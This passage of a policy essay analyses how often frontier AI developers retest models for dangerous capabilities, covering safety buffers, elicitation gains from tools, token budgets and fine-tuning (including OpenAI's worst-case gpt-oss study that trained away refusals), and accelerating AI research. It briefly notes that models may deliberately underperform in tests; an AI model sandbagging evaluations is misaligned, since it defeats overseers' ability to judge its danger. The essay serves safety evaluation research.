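OpenAI had dropped its twofold rule by April 2025. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company explained that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so it was releasing better models more often. It wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. OpenAI did not give this as its reason for dropping the rule, but training computation is a less useful measure if models can improve a lot with little extra training.

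Google's framework no longer has a fixed multiple or number of months either, and it contains no explanation for the change.

These are good reasons not to rely on one number, but a number could still serve as a backstop. A company could promise a full test at least once a year and still test earlier when its own measurements called for it. Outsiders could easily check whether the company kept that promise, but they cannot check whether it has correctly judged an improvement to be immaterial.

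### Google's current sequence

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework has a sequence of checks in place of a schedule:

1. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model.
2. After further post-training, it checks whether the new version is materially more capable than the last version it fully assessed. This check draws on general benchmarks and on facts such as the model's origin, its size and the kinds of data it handles.
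3. It may also run light versions of its early warning evaluations, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the version remains below the capability level.
4. Before releasing the version, it carries out another full assessment if two conditions hold. The version must have meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google must believe that this could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

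Google can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The responsible governance body must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the capability level. This seems reasonable because the decision does not assume that the model is below that level.

The second step's comparison with the last fully assessed version is also well chosen. Suppose a developer treats a rise of 10 points on a benchmark as material, and each update adds 3 points. If the developer compared each update with the one before, no update would count as material. The fourth update, however, is 12 points above the last fully assessed version, so it does count under the second step.

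The two conditions in the fourth step allow Google to skip a full assessment of a version that has clearly improved. This can be sensible if the previous version was far below the critical level, but it's riskier if that version was just under the alert threshold, because a modest improvement could use up much of the buffer.

The alert threshold is hard to judge because Google has not published a figure for a material increase. In 2024, the interval between tests was a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. For later versions of a model, the interval is now, in effect, the largest improvement that Google would not consider material. The safety buffer has to be larger than that improvement plus the other terms in the sum, and an outsider who knows the size of neither the buffer nor the improvement cannot tell whether it is.

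The decision also depends on what counts as a new model. Google treats versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A version with much more post-training might therefore go through the second step instead of automatically getting a full assessment. K3.1 Pro would probably have counted as a later version of K3 under this definition.

### Anthropic's reports and OpenAI's tests

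Anthropic still follows a three-to-six-month cycle, but the cycle now applies to its Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, each report covers every model the company had released to the public as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It includes test results for each model and an assessment of the overall risk. The policy does not require Anthropic to repeat the tests for each report, so a report published in October could use tests from April.

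Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any model that it publicly releases and considers significantly more capable than all the models it has already analysed. The analysis must cover risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but it does not have to cover cyber attacks. A separate trigger applies to models that only Anthropic's staff use.

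The rule for public models requires an analysis only when there is both a release and a measured jump. If outsiders found a much better way to use an existing model, the rule would not require an analysis before the next Risk Report. Anthropic says it wants the reports to stay applicable for several months. This presumption of safety resembles the one behind periodic testing, but the policy no longer has a numerical buffer to support it.

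OpenAI's 2025 framework starts from deployments. OpenAI tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risk. Its examples include:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- AI agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, even if only staff use them
- significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights
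- small updates, or smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

The third example addresses a gap in rules based on training. Opening a model to fine-tuning can make it more dangerous even if the developer has not trained it further.

OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, its internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities. Reserving deep dives for unclear cases makes frequent testing practical, but the automated tests have to be sensitive enough to show when a deep dive is needed.

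OpenAI can also choose a version to test during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Its experience with a model called Astra shows why testing before release matters. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in the unreleased model, and that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two levels for cyber capability. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level.

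The evaluations came early enough to protect customers. But according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required monitoring only for reinforcement learning and evaluations until it reached its conclusion on 7 August, after which it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. An earlier test might have led the company to extend the monitoring sooner.

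OpenAI announced in the same post that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described reviews of a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

### The duties in the EU's code

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines several triggers for testing. A company that signs it must complete a full risk assessment before putting a covered model on the market. During the rest of the model's life, the company runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses, based on, for example, time, training computation or stage of development.

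The company also has to update its Model Report, which explains to the EU's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how OpenAI meets the code, gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI completes a risk assessment before it updates the report. When a company deliberately makes a change to a model that calls for an update, the code requires it to finish the new assessment before offering the changed model.

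There is also a six-month limit for a company's most capable models. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Report for these models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's own criteria.

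This is the closest current equivalent to the old numerical rules, but it is weaker than a promise to test every six months. To use the first exception, a company has to know that capabilities have not changed, and without new tests it might have missed a change. Even if the weights are the same, outsiders may have found better ways to use them. The second exception saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but many customers may keep using the old model after its successor arrives.

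### Should a test depend on noticing a jump?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, rated twelve companies on 65 criteria and gave Google 10% for evaluation frequency. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, so Google's low mark was not unusual. The study's objection was that the frequency of tests would depend on noticing a jump in capability, which might by then be too large for the company's safeguards.

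The study came out before version 3.1 of Google's framework, which describes a check after post-training. The best reply to the criticism builds on that check: a developer can run cheap general benchmarks on every version and order a full test whenever the scores rise enough, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to notice a jump by chance. Ruan and colleagues found that one combination of benchmark scores captured most of the differences between models, which supports this approach.

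The reply works well for broad improvements but is less convincing for narrow ones, such as K3.1 Pro's gain in hacking, which its coding score barely reflected. A developer should therefore run some automated hacking tasks on every version, whatever the general benchmarks show. Google's third step allows such tests but does not require them.

Noise limits what a quick test can detect. If a model answers 60% of 1,000 independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 1.5 percentage points. If two such versions answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.2 points. A developer that ordered a full test after every 2-point rise would often be reacting to chance, while one that waited for a 10-point rise could miss smaller improvements that matter. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces the noise,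 and comparing each version with the last fully tested one prevents small improvements from accumulating unnoticed.

The other part of the criticism is harder to answer, because testing every finished version shortens the time before anyone notices a jump but does not make the jump smaller. Google typically runs its capability check when a post-training run is complete. If that run is very long, the model could cross the whole buffer before the first check. A developer could reduce this risk by saving copies of the model during the run and testing each one. It might then see a score rise from 30 to 45 to 60 and stop to investigate, whereas a single test at the end would have shown a jump from 30 to 80.

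The critics are right that a developer should not rely on noticing jumps in capability. A fixed limit on the time between full tests would cover the cases that benchmarks miss. But the critics ask too much if they want every full test to follow a calendar. A developer that checks every version and sets a deadline for the next full test gets most of the benefit without repeating months of expert work for each update.

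### Working out how long to wait

A developer can calculate that final date for the next test from the last score. In the earlier worked example, the critical level was 64 hours, task length doubled every 4 months, and the allowances for everything except growth before the next test totaled 3 doublings. Subtracting those 3 doublings from the distance between the last score and the critical level gives the amount of growth that can occur before the next test.

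| Last score | Distance to critical level | Left for growth | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 doublings | 3 doublings | 12 months |
| 2 hours | 5 doublings | 2 doublings | 8 months |
| 4 hours | 4 doublings | 1 doubling | 4 months |
| 8 hours | 3 doublings | None | No wait |

Testing every 4 months would be stricter than necessary for a model that scored 1 hour, but waiting a year relies much more on the forecast. If task length doubled every 3 months instead of every 4, it would grow by a third of a doubling more than planned during a 4-month wait. During a 12-month wait, it would grow by a whole extra doubling, which is as much as the developer had set aside for a jump.

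The developer can guard against this by also setting a limit on inputs and testing at whichever limit comes first. If effective compute grows ninefold a year in this example, each doubling of task length corresponds to about a 2.1-fold increase in compute. A model that scored 4 hours would need another test after one such increase. Testing at every fourfold increase in compute would allow almost 2 doublings between tests, and testing at every sixfold increase would allow almost 2.5. With these allowances, only OpenAI's old twofold rule would have been strict enough for a model right at the alert threshold.

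Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model was just below the dangerous level, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. Developers could also shorten the testing interval each time the score rises, even when a model is further from the dangerous level.

The wait also has to include the time the next test takes. Anthropic wanted to finish its comprehensive tests, and decide how to respond to the results, within about a month. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows about 20% in a month, so a test that begins after a fourfold increase produces its result after a 4.8-fold increase. A developer with a 4-month limit and a month-long test should start the test after 3 months.

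These calculations apply to a line of models that keeps improving. A model that stays in use after its successor arrives needs its own retest date, because neither growth in training nor the next launch will prompt anyone to retest the old weights.

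## Allowing for fine-tuning and better elicitation

A model's weights don't change after a test, but people can get more out of them through better elicitation. In the worked example, the developer allowed one doubling of task length for this. Recent measurements suggest that one doubling is too little for some dangers, especially cyber attacks.

### How the same weights can do more

The twentyfold improvement on CyberSecEval 2 that Shah and colleagues cite comes from Project Naptime, by Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero security team. The original testers had shown each model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would break it, with no room to reason before answering. Glazunov and Brand let existing models reason at length, run code, inspect the program as it ran and have their answers checked automatically.

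On tests of buffer overflows, a common memory-safety flaw, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% with a single attempt and to 100% with ten. More attempts alone would not have produced this gain, since the model scored only 20% when Glazunov and Brand reran the old test with 20 attempts.

Other gains were smaller. On a second set of memory-corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo went from 16% to 36% with one attempt and 76% with 20. Part of that gain came from an unintended shortcut in the test programs, and without it the score with 20 attempts was 55%. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from only 2% to 4% on the buffer overflow tests with one attempt. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% with 20 attempts, then 72% after the researchers added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

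That sentence worked by telling the model what the task was. Tools make up for things a model does badly alone, such as exact arithmetic. More computation at run time lets a model reason for longer, recover from mistakes or try again. Agent software, often called a scaffold, combines these by splitting up a task, running the tools and passing the results back to the model. Fine-tuning, unlike the other methods, changes the model's weights, but it usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training.

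### What training computation does not record

Nothing that Glazunov and Brand did would have changed GPT-4 Turbo's pretraining computation, the amount used in its main training run.

A test schedule based on training computation may barely reflect even a developer's own improvements. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Under such a schedule, GPT-5 would have counted as a step backwards from GPT-4.5.

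The table shows who decides when each kind of improvement happens.

| Change | Who decides when | Effect on the developer's training total |
|---|---|---|
| More post-training | The developer | Often small |
| New tools or higher limits in the developer's product | The developer | None |
| A better prompt or agent program | Any user | None |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | The customer, within the developer's limits | None, unless the developer counts customers' training |
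| Fine-tuning of downloaded weights | Anyone with a copy | None |

A developer can test its own post-training and new tools before customers get them, and Google's check for a material change in capability is meant for later versions with such changes. But, as Shah and colleagues warned, a developer cannot control when users discover a better elicitation method, which could make every copy already in use more capable at once.

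### Converting a gain into training computation

A developer that measures its buffer in effective compute needs these gains in the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, worked out a conversion, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computation *C* gets a higher score with some enhancement. They estimate *C′*, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that score. The gain is then:

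compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a fine-tuned copy picked the one it rated most likely to be right. This method beat a 175-billion-parameter model from the same family that had only learned from worked examples. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the method improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would have.

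Davidson and colleagues sometimes estimated the gain from a trend when they had no such pair to compare. For example, better feedback for a model that checks solutions raised scores on a mathematics test by 8 percentage points. On the same test, 200 times as much training computation had added 20 points. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of computation, the better feedback was equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

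The table gives some of their results. It shows fine-tuning computation as a share of the original training computation, and running cost as a multiple of the model's previous running cost.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 | None | 10x |
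| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200x |
| An agent that explores many possible solutions to a programming task | More than 10 | None | 80x |
| Better selection among programs the model has written | About 6 | 0.45% | Less than 2x |

Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training computation cost about $50 million by the survey's estimate, those limits would be $500,000 and $5,000. Far more people can afford to fine-tune a leading model than to train one.

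The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, whose authors had an incentive to pick tests on which their methods did well. The conversion is also unreliable where extra training hardly helps, because even a modest improvement then produces an enormous figure. It gave one data-cleaning method a figure of 1,700 on a hard mathematics benchmark and 5 on an easier one. A developer also can't safely multiply the gains from several methods, because Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining them brings diminishing returns.

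These gains are also measured against a model without the enhancement. If a tester already uses every method in the table, the score reflects those gains, and the buffer only has to cover future methods. If a tester uses none of them, the table shows roughly how much the test could miss.

### Gains measured in 2025 and 2026

The survey predates reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same conversion to them. On a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a middle value of about 10. The extra training probably required less than 20% more computation.

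A developer that tested after every fourfold increase in training computation would therefore have recorded at most a 1.2-fold increase, when the true gain was closer to tenfold. Training accounted for only part of that gain. In Epoch AI's comparison of two Claude models, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning contributed about equally, so each would account for a factor of about three in a tenfold gain. These estimates are uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. The gain also varied across benchmarks, and about a tenth of them showed essentially no improvement.

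The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how models' hacking performance changes with the amount of computation they can use per attempt. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit per attempt from 10 million to 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Attempts at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. AISI warned that a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold.

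A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured the gain by the length, in human working time, of the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, that length rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models. Those gains are 2.6 and 2.8 doublings, and they came from a setting that a user can adjust without changing the model's weights.

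The token limit also affected the measured rate of progress, which was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million for models released over the previous year. A developer that tests with a low token limit may therefore underestimate both current capability and how much it will grow before the next test.

Other subjects benefit less evenly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits well above those that testers usually set, on benchmarks in several fields:

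| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

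The two software results look reassuring mainly because testers already use large limits on software tasks. The mathematics result is less precise than it looks because the sample had only 12 problems, so solving one more would raise the score by about 8 percentage points.

On HealthBench, raising the computation limit more than 600-fold had almost no effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when testers told models whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they did not. More computation seems to help most when a model can find out whether it has succeeded. A hacker usually learns quickly whether an attack has worked, but a novice following a laboratory procedure may wait days to find out. A developer should therefore make a larger elicitation allowance for cyber than for biology, unless its own tests show otherwise.

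Agent software can also produce large gains. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in a software repair benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. But some of the apparent gain from better software may come from extra computation. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a scaffold that made a coding agent stop and report its difficulties raised scores with the model unchanged, but it also used more computation in every comparison. A developer that adds one full allowance for better software and another for longer runs may therefore count part of the same gain twice.

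### How much of the buffer is left

In the worked example, a model that scores just under the 4-hour alert threshold has a safety buffer of 4 doublings before it reaches the critical level. Its weights are fixed, so after allowing half a doubling for measurement error, the remaining 3.5 doublings can absorb gains from better elicitation, including any unexpected gains from a new method.

If the testers had used a small token limit, a gain like the one AISI measured for the best models would use up 2.8 of the 3.5 doublings, leaving 0.7. If they had already used 50 million tokens per attempt, their score would include that gain and most of the 3.5 doublings would remain. Two developers can therefore report the same score but have very different margins.

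The earlier calculation of test intervals equated each doubling of task length with about a 2.1-fold increase in effective compute. At that rate, 3.5 doublings correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of about 13. A new method with a gain of 5 would use 2.2 doublings, one with a gain of 10 would use 3.1, and one with a gain of 20 would use 4.1 and take the model past the critical level. The single doubling in the original calculation covers a gain of only about 2.1, less than that of most enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

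Now suppose more post-training adds 2 doublings, and the developer releases the update without a full test. The score on record is still 4 hours, but a new test would show about 16, only 1.5 doublings below the critical level. If users then found a way to gain 2.8 doublings, the model would pass that level by more than one doubling, even though neither improvement would have been enough alone.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

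A developer that plans to release a model's weights can first try to make the improvements itself. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a technically skilled attacker who had a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which are probably better than those most attackers have.

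They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while general ability stayed about the same. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges. They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below "High", the lower of its two capability levels.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. It scored about the same as o3 on tests run by SecureBio, and it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the improvement was within the margin of error, and o3 scored higher on every test where the models' scores differed measurably. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model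 had not reached High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had not refused the hacking tests and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. The model's remaining mistakes were mostly general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and it had already been trained extensively to reduce them.

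Another study from the same year found that improvements that take little compute can matter more. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, used just eight GPU-hours to raise an older open model's score on a hacking test by more than 40% relative to its starting point. Both results can be right, because a model that has already had a great deal of reinforcement learning may have less left to gain, and the tests differed too. A developer cannot use either figure as a general allowance for fine-tuning.

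Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were fairly small, their agent software was simple, and they did not retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data. They also fine-tuned only their own model, so comparisons with other open models understate what those models could do.

The study has two further gaps for someone judging a safety buffer. It indicates that the model was below High but not how far below, because neither o3's distance from that level nor the fine-tuned model's has been measured. It also tested the elicitation methods of August 2025, whereas anyone with the weights can now apply those of late 2026, and newer ones for as long as the model is worth using.

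### When the developer cannot retest

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it loses most of its options for responding to an alert. It cannot withdraw the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer can no longer see how people use the model, and that someone who removes its safeguards can share the altered version with many others. The framework, written by Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, defends open release for its benefits to research, competition and cyber defence, but concludes that developers should set capability triggers more conservatively for open models.

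A developer that releases a model's weights needs a larger buffer, because it has to last for the useful life of the weights instead of only until the next test and the response to it. Suppose better elicitation adds one doubling of task length a year, people use the weights for three years, and outsiders' fine-tuning adds two doublings. With another half a doubling for measurement error, the buffer is 5.5 doublings. The developer should then release the weights only if the model scores below about 1.4 hours, or about 42 minutes if the buffer includes a further doubling for an unexpected jump.

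Enforcing that limit on a single release achieves little if attackers can already download an equally or more capable model. OpenAI gave this argument some weight for gpt-oss, because another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of its biology tests. But if every developer reasons this way, each can add a little to what is available until open models reach the critical level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend considering a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds.

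Removing dangerous material from the training data can reduce what a released model knows, but others may be able to teach the model that material again. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. A version trained without the data removal scored 90.5%, which is a useful first estimate of how the released model might score if someone restored its hacking skills. The released model could score even higher if an outsider trained it on hacking more intensively than Moonshot did.

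Developers keep more control when they offer fine-tuning as a service than when they release a model's weights. Customers supply the examples, but the training takes place on the developer's computers and the new weights usually stay there. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode, notes that the provider of a service, unlike someone who releases weights, can also control later training.

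A developer whose fine-tuning service has thousands of customers cannot run a full test on every version they create, but it can test the most dangerous version its rules allow. For example, if customers may train on up to 10 million tokens, the developer's own specialists can use that allowance to make the model as dangerous as possible, then run the full test on the result. If that version stays below the alert threshold, less determined customers are unlikely to create one that exceeds it. The developer then needs a new full test only when it raises the limit, offers a stronger training method or changes the underlying model. It should also screen customers' data and run quick tests on a sample of their versions, because a customer may know of a method that the specialists did not try.

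### Practical rules for the elicitation allowance

Testers should measure capability on a version of the model that does not refuse. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above 20%, the approximate expert score. The zero was evidence only about the safeguards. A developer that wants to rely on refusals as a safeguard should test them separately.

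Testers should also record how the score changes with the amount of computation, instead of reporting one score at one limit. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with 5 million tokens per attempt, 25% with 10 million and 30% with 20 million. Each doubling adds 5 points, and if that continues, the model would solve 45% with 160 million, so 30% would be a poor estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve. If the score had levelled off at 10 million tokens, testers could be more confident in it, though a different scaffold might still raise it.

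Past enhancements are the best available guide to methods that nobody has invented yet. A developer can keep its old models and retest them with current tools, prompts and fine-tuning methods. The table shows hypothetical results after one year.

| Model | First score | Score with methods a year later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.6 doublings |
| Middle | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1 doubling |
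| Strongest | 1.5 hours | 4.2 hours | 1.5 doublings |

The allowance for the next model should be at least 1.5 doublings a year, rather than the average gain of about 1, because newer and larger models often gain more. GPT-4 Turbo gained far more from Project Naptime than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, Davidson and colleagues observed that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, and AISI found that newer models make better use of extra computation. In the worked example, raising the allowance from 1 to 1.5 would lower the alert threshold from 4 hours to about 2.8. The developer could instead keep the threshold at 4 hours and test every two months rather than every four, which makes up the same half doubling.

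The developer also needs a limit on post-training between full tests. The worked example set aside 1 doubling for growth over the interval, and any gains from post-training have to fit within it. An update that adds 2 doublings exceeds the limit even if the developer finishes it a week after the last test. Because quick tests are imprecise, it would be sensible to run a full test when they show a gain of half a doubling, from 4 hours to about 5.7.

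This limit is safer if set in terms of capability rather than computation, since Epoch AI's estimates suggest that reinforcement learning can achieve a great deal with little extra training. Narrow training needs a stricter rule. For example, a developer that adds hacking tasks to its reinforcement learning should repeat the full cyber test.

Changes outside the company should trigger testing too. Someone on the testing team should follow new agent programs and fine-tuning methods, and try the promising ones on every model still in use. If a method raises a model's capabilities by more than the allowance, the presumption of safety for that model ends immediately, even if its next scheduled test is months away.

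All these rules assume that testers can get a model to show what it can do. A model may underperform in tests, deliberately or not, so a low score supports the presumption of safety only as far as the developer can rule out underperformance.

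## Adjusting when progress speeds up

Every interval in the worked example is based on the assumption that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months. If progress speeds up, those intervals become too long, even though approximate continuity still holds.

In the example, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and task length doubles each time effective compute grows about 2.1-fold. Suppose AI systems take over part of the research and progress goes twice as fast, so that effective compute grows 81-fold a year (9 × 9). Task length still doubles with every 2.1-fold increase, but a doubling now takes two months.

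### The worked example at a faster pace

The developer's allowances for measurement error, better elicitation and a jump still add up to 2.5 doublings. Growth rises from 1 doubling to 2 over the four-month interval, and from half a doubling to 1 over the two-month response time. The buffer must therefore increase from 4 doublings to 5.5, which lowers the alert threshold from 4 hours to about 1.4.

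The developer could instead keep the threshold at 4 hours and test more often. That leaves room for 1.5 doublings, which now take three months. The response takes two of those months, so the next test has to come within one month.

| Pace | Task length doubles every | Threshold if tests stay four months apart | Interval if the threshold stays at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 months | 4 hours | 4 months |
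| 1.5 times | 2.7 months | 2.4 hours | 2 months |
| 2 times | 2 months | 1.4 hours | 1 month |
| 3 times | 1.3 months | 30 minutes | None |

At three times the original pace, the 1.5 doublings take only two months. The response time takes up all of that time, so no testing interval is short enough. Lowering the threshold to 30 minutes would work in theory, but it gives no warning to a developer whose models already score above that.

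A limit on inputs solves part of the problem. If the developer tests after every 2.1-fold increase in effective compute, the next test automatically comes after two months instead of four. But people still need two months to prepare safeguards, and that period now covers a full doubling instead of half of one. The buffer therefore has to be 4.5 doublings, which puts the threshold at about 2.8 hours.

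The developer may also be slow to notice the change. Suppose the pace doubles the day after a test and nobody realises until the next test, four months later. If measurement error and elicitation gains are as large as the developer allowed for, a line of models that started just under 4 hours reaches about 90 hours before the safeguards are ready. That is well past the critical level of 64 hours, even without a jump in capability.

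### When AI research speeds itself up

The large speed-up that Shah and colleagues consider plausible would come from a feedback loop in which AI systems that automate research help produce more AI systems, and more efficient ones, which can do still more research. The argument draws on economists' growth models, and a simple model of this kind shows when the loop would keep accelerating.

Let *R* be the total research done so far, and *A* the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given set of computers can do. Suppose that

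*A* = *R*ʳ

The exponent *r*, the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Each further doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. But if AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the speed of research, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before it. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

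| Return to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If *r* is above 1, growth runs away because each doubling takes less time than the last. At *r* = 2, the model predicts an unlimited number of doublings within 41 months, so something it leaves out, such as the physical limits of computers, would have to slow progress before then. Efficiency still follows the same smooth curve as total research grows, so runaway growth can satisfy approximate continuity while eventually making any fixed test interval too long.

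The condition is stricter if research also needs computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter about equally. In this model, doubling labour alone raises research output only 1.4-fold (the square root of 2), and *r* would have to be above 2 for runaway growth with a fixed set of computers.

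Nobody knows whether the loop is that strong. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks recent progress at Anthropic is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing grows faster. He still finds it plausible that computing would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Such a cap would matter a great deal for how powerful AI becomes, but it would be of little help to a tester, because a threefold speed-up is enough to leave the worked example with no interval.

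### Speeding up safety work to match

If a runaway loop leaves people too little time to react, Shah and colleagues say, as Albanie told Filan, that AI may have to take on more of the safety work. They also want their approach to be "anytime", meaning that a developer could put safeguards in place quickly if it had to, so they favour methods that fit easily into existing training.

In the worked example, if the pace of progress doubled, a developer could keep the 4-hour threshold by halving both its test interval and its response time. If the pace tripled, a developer that cut its response time to one month would have to test every month to keep that threshold.

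AI should be able to speed up some of the work. AI systems can already write code, so they can help build test tasks, read through records of attempts and train filters for dangerous requests. But AI can't shorten the eight weeks of laboratory work in a trial like Active Site's, and the people who sign off a safety case need time to understand it. Relying on a model to test itself or its successor is also risky, because models may underperform on purpose.

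Shah and colleagues say their approach is not mainly aimed at building AI that can do safety research, though developers could adapt it for that purpose. The reply therefore identifies what would have to happen without showing that it will. For dangers a developer can foresee, finishing the safeguards before any alert is more dependable. The response time would then be zero, so even at triple the pace in the example, the developer could still leave two months between tests.

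### The fall in OpenAI's loss

The most dramatic recent evidence of a speed-up concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its main training run. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a measure that developers could share when setting safety standards. As a first contribution, he published OpenAI's own record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed set of data from the company's code.

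According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

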